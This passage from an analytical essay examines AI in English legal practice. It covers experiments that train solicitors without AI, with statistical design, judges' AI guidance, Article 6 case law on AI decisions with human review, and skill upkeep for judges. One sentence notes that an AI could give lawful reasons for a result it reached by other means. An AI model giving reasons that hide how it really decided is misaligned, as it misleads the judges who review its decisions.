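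Choosing which tasks trainees should do without AI is harder than setting the number of hours. A firm should choose tasks that exercise the skills a person needs to find fault with an AI's work. Today these would include deciding which facts matter, reading a judgment closely and anticipating the other side's best argument. A firm may be tempted to keep whatever its partners did when they were young, including work that taught them little, such as correcting cross-references in a contract by hand, which is dull and which software does well. The list of tasks will need revising every year or so as the tools improve.

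### How the exercise can fail

Some trainees will use AI in secret, as participants did in Shen and Tamkin's trial runs. A firm can reduce this by holding the exercise in a room with its own computers. The conversation with the senior lawyer also helps, since a trainee who has not read the cases will struggle to explain why she rejected them. If the firm keeps the notes out of decisions about pay and promotion, trainees have less to gain from cheating.

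Lack of feedback is probably a greater danger, because the senior lawyer's hour and a half is the easiest part to cut in a busy month. A trainee who writes 24 notes that nobody reads may become quicker at making the same mistakes. A firm with time for only 12 proper discussions would do better to hold 12 exercises than 24 without feedback.

### A seeded-error test

In *The AI competence test every junior solicitor should pass* (Legal Futures, 2026), Gleb Tsipursky proposes a half-hour exercise in which junior solicitors correct an AI-assisted memo containing one sound point of law, one plausible but unsupported claim and one real ambiguity. The firm would score them on checking sources, legal reasoning and knowing when to ask for help.

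This could show a supervisor where one trainee needs to improve. A firm needs two groups of trainees and many more planted errors to find out whether training without AI works.

It should assign trainees to the two groups at random. One group does the monthly exercises as described. The other spends the same hours on the same problems and gets the same amount of criticism from senior lawyers, but uses AI from the start. If the amount of criticism differed, the first group might do better merely because it had received more. After two years, both groups review a set of AI memos within a realistic time limit, and the markers do not know which group each trainee was in.

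Suppose the memos contain 20 planted errors. Trainees with protected training find 15 on average, or 75%, and the others find 11, or 55%. Before the firm celebrates, it should look at how many sound passages each group wrongly marked as errors. Say there are 40 sound passages, and the other group wrongly marks 2 of them. These are two possible results for the group with protected training:

| Group | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 40 | Ability to tell errors from sound work (*d′*) |
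|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with AI | 11 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Protected training, first result | 15 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Protected training, second result | 15 | 6 | 1.7 |

The last column uses a standard measure from psychology, called d-prime:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors found) − *z*(share of sound passages wrongly marked)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the first result, the protected group is better at telling errors from sound work. In the second, it is no better at this than the other group and finds more errors because it objects to more of the work, whether sound or not. A firm could get the same effect by telling people to be more suspicious.

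The firm also has to rule out luck. If each group made only 20 judgements about planted errors, a gap of four or more would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time, even if the training made no difference. The usual formula for the number of judgements needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. With *p*₁ at 75% and *p*₂ at 55%, the formula gives 86 per group. A slightly more cautious version gives 89, so the firm needs about 90 per group.

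These judgements must be independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you predict the next. They would be independent if 90 trainees each looked at one error, but not if five trainees each looked at 20, even though that would produce 100 judgements. A careful trainee tends to find most of the errors and a careless one tends to miss them, so a trainee's twentieth judgement adds less information than the first. One unusually careful trainee in a group of five could create much of the gap.

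To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of judgements needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number each person makes and *r* measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each trainee judges 20 errors and *r* is 0.1, the firm needs 2.9 times as many judgements, or 261 per group, so each group needs 14 trainees. If *r* is 0.3, each group needs 31. Nobody knows the value of *r* for lawyers checking AI memos, so the firm would have to estimate it from a small trial first. A large firm could probably find enough trainees, but most firms would have to join with others.

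The planted errors should include invented cases, misread judgments and missing arguments, and the firm should report results for each type separately. Missing arguments matter most to Lord Sales's case, but measuring them separately requires more trainees. If only 5 of the 20 errors are missing arguments, and *r* is again 0.1, the firm needs 26 trainees per group to detect the same gap on those errors alone.

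A smaller effect would be much harder to detect. If protected training raised the share of errors found from 55% to 65%, the firm would need about 375 independent judgements per group instead of 90. A trial with 14 trainees in each group could easily miss an improvement of that size, so the SRA should not treat a single trial showing no benefit as proof that protected training is useless. Even a large trial would test trainees after only two years. The firms would have to test the same people again in their thirties to learn whether an early advantage lasts through a decade of working with AI.

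## Judges: keeping the ability to check an AI decision

According to Hilborne, Lord Sales said the judiciary "faces the same problem" as law firms, because judges who rely on AI could lose the skill to check it. The courts have less control over the problem than firms do, because the courts rely on others to train their recruits.

### From junior lawyer to judge

The independent Judicial Appointments Commission selects most judges in England and Wales from lawyers who apply. A district judge, who hears everyday civil and family cases, needs at least five years' legal experience after qualifying, and a High Court judge normally needs at least seven, though most judges have far more. The Commission also usually expects applicants for a salaried post to have sat part-time first. For example, a solicitor might hear small claims as a deputy district judge for a few weeks a year and spend the rest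 in practice. Magistrates, the volunteers who decide most criminal cases, are the main exception because they need no legal qualification.

A gap in junior lawyers' training would take about twenty years to reach the senior courts. Until then, most senior judges will have trained before generative AI, so the quality of today's judgments would not reveal the gap.

The Judicial College trains judges once they are appointed. New judges take an induction course on running hearings and giving judgment, then return for further training during their careers. These courses last only days because the College can assume that its students are experienced lawyers. If that experience no longer guaranteed legal judgement, a few more days of training would not make up for it. The Commission could at least test candidates for legal judgement. It already uses written tests and role-plays for many posts, and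 could ask candidates to find mistakes planted in a draft judgment.

### What judges may use AI for

Judges may use AI to help them prepare cases but not to decide them. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, set out this rule on 9 October 2026 in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. Judges must review, verify and approve any AI output they use.

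Judges already have a secure version of Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, as a minister told Parliament in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Courts*). The courts have also piloted AI for summarising and transcribing material, building chronologies and analysing documents. The pilots tested how much human checking the output needs, but Rose did not report the results. According to Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system*, one tax tribunal judge explained in a decision that he treated AI summaries of documents as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with AI.

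On 9 June 2026 the government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases. *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* described their work as "routine casework, including research and case analysis". Officials compared them to paralegals and said they would play no part in judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. Developers had yet to build them, and the government promised trials in controlled conditions before any court used them. The plan goes beyond the judiciary's own guidance, which warned judges against using AI for legal research or analysis, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary in *AI and the Judiciary*.

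The government's announcement does not cover how judges will keep their own skills. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports any such provision in the position statement. The Judicial College will continue to give judges training and practical support, but the reports do not mention practice without AI.

The rule against displacing a judge's reasoning indirectly protects her skill, because she has to reason through every case, but a bad summary can still mislead her. Suppose the café owner's dispute with her builder reaches court, and an AI chronology lists the 1 March deadline and the end of the contract in April but leaves out the email that gave the builder two more weeks. The judge could comply with the position statement by doing all the reasoning herself and checking every date on the list, and still decide the case wrongly, because she would find the email only by reading the correspondence.

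### Approving instead of deciding

Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court justice, doubts that AI will stay at the edges of judicial work. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), a speech he gave in Oxford in May, he predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people who use AI to write them without a lawyer. AI can draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it. He thinks that summaries and better case management will not save enough time, and that taxpayers are unlikely to fund many more judges. The courts will therefore be under pressure to let AI write the first drafts of judgments.

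If judges mostly reviewed such drafts, Briggs asked, "how good would that be in developing, or even maintaining, their judicial skills?" He did not answer the question or cite research on it. The closest evidence is that the computer science students who reviewed an AI's changes understood their own code less well than those who wrote more of it.

Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the two judges who decided *Ayinde*, wants judges to be free from "hidden dependencies" that shape the answer before they have fully reasoned towards it. People tend to defer to systems that seem technical and neutral, she said in a speech that Legal Futures reported in *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence*. Wrong suggestions often misled even the most experienced of the radiologists, which gives her concern some support. Like a solicitor, a judge could guard against this by writing down a provisional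 view before opening the AI's draft.

Judges have an advantage over a solicitor who checks an AI memo alone. In an English court each side researches the law and attacks the other's case, so judges have always spent much of their time testing other people's work. If both sides could comment on an AI's draft judgment, the losing side would have a strong reason to look for a missing argument. In *Ayinde*, the council's solicitor discovered the false cases. Because the parties check each other's research, Lord Sales's fear about judges who stop researching is less serious than his fear about those who stop analysing. But the advantage is smallest where neither side has a lawyer, and Briggs expects many more such cases.

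Lord Sumption, who opposes AI judges, wants people to check AI material for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy, Scottish Legal News reported. Suppose a judge is deciding whether it is reasonable to evict a tenant who has paid her rent late. An AI summary might correctly list four late payments and call her a persistent late payer. The judge might notice that all four fell while she was in hospital, and see her differently. Checking the summary against a database would not show that the description was misleading. Sumption thinks judges need empathy for this, but a judge who has heard a few hundred tenants explain their arrears will also know to ask what happened in those months.

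### What Article 6 requires of a human court

Lord Sales is more willing than Sumption to experiment. In his model, AI decides first and a human court reviews the result. This could cover regulatory, planning and welfare decisions, and he thought low-value civil disputes were another obvious field to try.

Any such scheme would have to satisfy Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 entitles people to have their civil rights and obligations, and any criminal charge against them, decided at a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets the Convention, and UK courts must take its decisions into account.

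The Strasbourg court has long accepted that the first decision-maker need not be an independent tribunal. In *Albert and Le Compte v Belgium* (1983), a case about disciplining doctors, it held that a professional body could decide first, provided that a court with "full jurisdiction" could then review the decision. Later cases show that full jurisdiction does not always mean the power to decide everything again.

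In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a planning inspector upheld an order to demolish two buildings. The inspector was not fully independent, because a government minister could take the case away from him, and the High Court could correct only errors of law. The Strasbourg court still found no breach, because planning was a specialised field, the inspector had followed a fair procedure much like a court's, and the High Court could have overturned findings that were irrational or unsupported by evidence.

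*Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006) had the opposite result. Ms Tsfayo had claimed housing and council tax benefit late, and said she had not known anything was wrong until her landlord tried to evict her. Three councillors from the council that had refused her claim heard her appeal and decided that she must have received some of its letters, according to the copy of the judgment on the legal database Lexploria. The Strasbourg court found a breach because deciding whether she was telling the truth required no specialist knowledge, the councillors were not independent of the council, and the High Court could not hear her evidence again and decide whether to believe her.

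Nine years later, in *Ali v United Kingdom* (2015), the same court considered another dispute about whether a letter had arrived. A council officer had decided that a homeless woman received a letter warning her what would happen if she refused an offer of housing. The county court could review only points of law, but this time the Strasbourg court found no breach. It treated the finding about the letter as one part of a wider welfare decision, made under a scheme with several safeguards.

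These cases give Lord Sales's suggestion reasonable support for planning decisions but leave more doubt about welfare decisions, especially those that depend on whether somebody is honest. The decision-makers in these cases were also human. The planning inspector held an inquiry at which both sides could give evidence, and an AI system that only read a form would lack that safeguard.

Article 6 is also relevant to judges' skill. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), where a minister had passed over candidates whom an expert committee ranked more highly, the Strasbourg court held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, including their technical competence. The case was about how a country appoints judges, so it would be hard to use against a court whose judges had gradually lost their skills. But it does show that a reviewing court needs more than the power to overturn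 a decision.

### A full rehearing or a check for legal error

Suppose a woman with arthritis claims a disability benefit, and the result depends on whether she can cook a simple meal on more than half the days in a year. An AI system refuses her claim because her doctor wrote that she "manages simple meals". She replies that the doctor saw her on a good day.

In a full rehearing, the judge would ask the woman what she cooked last week and what happened when she tried to lift a pan, then decide whether to believe her. A judge who could correct only legal errors would ask whether the AI had applied the right test and had some evidence for its answer. It had done both, so the refusal would probably stand even if the judge suspected she was right. If the file also contained her diary of bad days and the AI had ignored it, that could be a legal error, but the judge would have to read the file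 to discover it.

| | Full rehearing | Check for legal error |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge asks | What is the right decision? | Did the AI decide lawfully? |
| Usual evidence | The claimant in person and the whole file | The AI's reasons and the documents |
| Mistakes the judge can correct | Mistakes of fact, judgement and law | A wrong legal test, ignored evidence, unfair procedure or an irrational result |
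| Skills the judge practises | Nearly all those of an ordinary trial | Mainly legal analysis |

A check for legal error also depends heavily on the AI's reasons. Sales warned in his 2025 lecture that some systems are so complex that nobody can fully follow how they reach a decision, and that courts should be careful with reasons written after the decision. An AI could give lawful reasons for a result it reached in some other way. A judge who rehears the case avoids this problem because she decides it for herself.

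Rehearing cases need not take judges much more time than checking them for legal error if few people appeal. To use invented figures, suppose 1,000 small disputes now take a judge two hours each, or 2,000 hours in total. AI decides them all instead, and 100 of the losers appeal. Rehearing those 100 cases takes 200 hours, while checking them only for legal error, at 45 minutes each, takes 75 hours. Either way, the courts save at least 90% of the judges' time. Rehearing takes 125 hours more, but it keeps judges in practice at finding facts. Neither kind of review helps people who wrongly lose and do not appeal.

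Full rehearings would become harder to defend if AI made better decisions than judges. Local Government Lawyer reports that Birss "would not like to bet against" this, although he did not think it was near. A judge who decides the whole case again has more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one, as in the example of the solicitor who spoiled good letters. Checking only for legal errors reduces that risk but leaves more of the AI's factual mistakes uncorrected.

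The effect of using AI depends on whose work it takes over. Government officials make the first decision on most benefit claims, and a claimant who disagrees can appeal to a tribunal that decides the case afresh. If AI replaced only the officials, the tribunal's judges would get as much practice as they do now, but if it replaced the tribunal, claimants could appeal only on points of law.

Low-value civil disputes are different because judges decide them now. Many new judges learn the job by hearing these cases as part-time deputies. Briggs guesses that the public might also accept a machine's decision on a small dispute, such as one over a second-hand kettle, though not one that put somebody's home at risk. If the courts followed both suggestions, a new judge's first case could be one that matters a great deal to the people in it. The courts could avoid this by keeping some small claims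 for new judges, though this would take a little more time. Hilborne's report does not connect Lord Sales's suggestion about small disputes with his worry about training.

### When the parties agree to a machine

People can also waive some of their Article 6 rights, as businesses often do when they agree to private arbitration. Lord Sales said that a properly informed and voluntary waiver already has a "recognised place" in the case law.

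The waiver has to be clear, and people need enough protection to understand what they are giving up. In *Pfeifer and Plankl v Austria* (1992), two judges who should not have sat in a man's criminal trial did so with his consent. The Strasbourg court did not accept his waiver, because a judge had asked him for it without his lawyer present and he could not be expected to understand what it meant. A person without a lawyer who ticks a box to accept an AI decision could be in much the same position.

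The choice must also be free. The speed skater Claudia Pechstein had to accept arbitration if she wanted to compete professionally. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the Strasbourg court held that this was not a free choice, so the arbitrators had to give her the protections of Article 6. A landlord who required every tenant to accept AI decisions would probably face the same objection. It is less clear whether a court would consider the choice free if an injured cyclist could have an AI decision today or wait two years for a judge.

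A valid waiver removes the need for a skilled human check in that case, unless the parties keep a right of appeal. Vos said in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* that an appeal to a human judge would make AI decisions more attractive. If he is right, even a system based on consent would need some judges who can still assess an injury claim for themselves.

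### Practice for serving judges

The Judicial College could give serving judges regular practice with old cases and AI drafts containing planted mistakes, as law firms could for their reviewers. Appeals would be good material because a higher court has already explained in detail what went wrong. A judge could also decide one case a month without any AI, which would add little to the courts' workload while AI is confined to supporting tasks.

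The courts could not copy the pilots' licence check, because Parliament protects judges from pressure by making them hard to remove. A High Court judge loses office only if both Houses vote for it. A government that could suspend judges for failing a skills test might be tempted to use that power on those who rule against it. The judiciary would have to run any tests itself and use the results for training.

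The judiciary in England and Wales could also keep better records of judges' use of AI. In Brazil, judges may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must record its use automatically, according to Briggs. With similar records, the judiciary could see which judges almost never change an AI's draft. Some of them might just be getting good drafts, so a colleague would need to read a few of their cases before drawing a conclusion.

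None of this will help much if judges have no time to check. Brazil has a backlog of about 80 million cases, and Briggs cites a study in which judges there made an average of nine decisions per working day. In a day of seven and a half hours, that leaves 50 minutes for each decision, including reading the papers.
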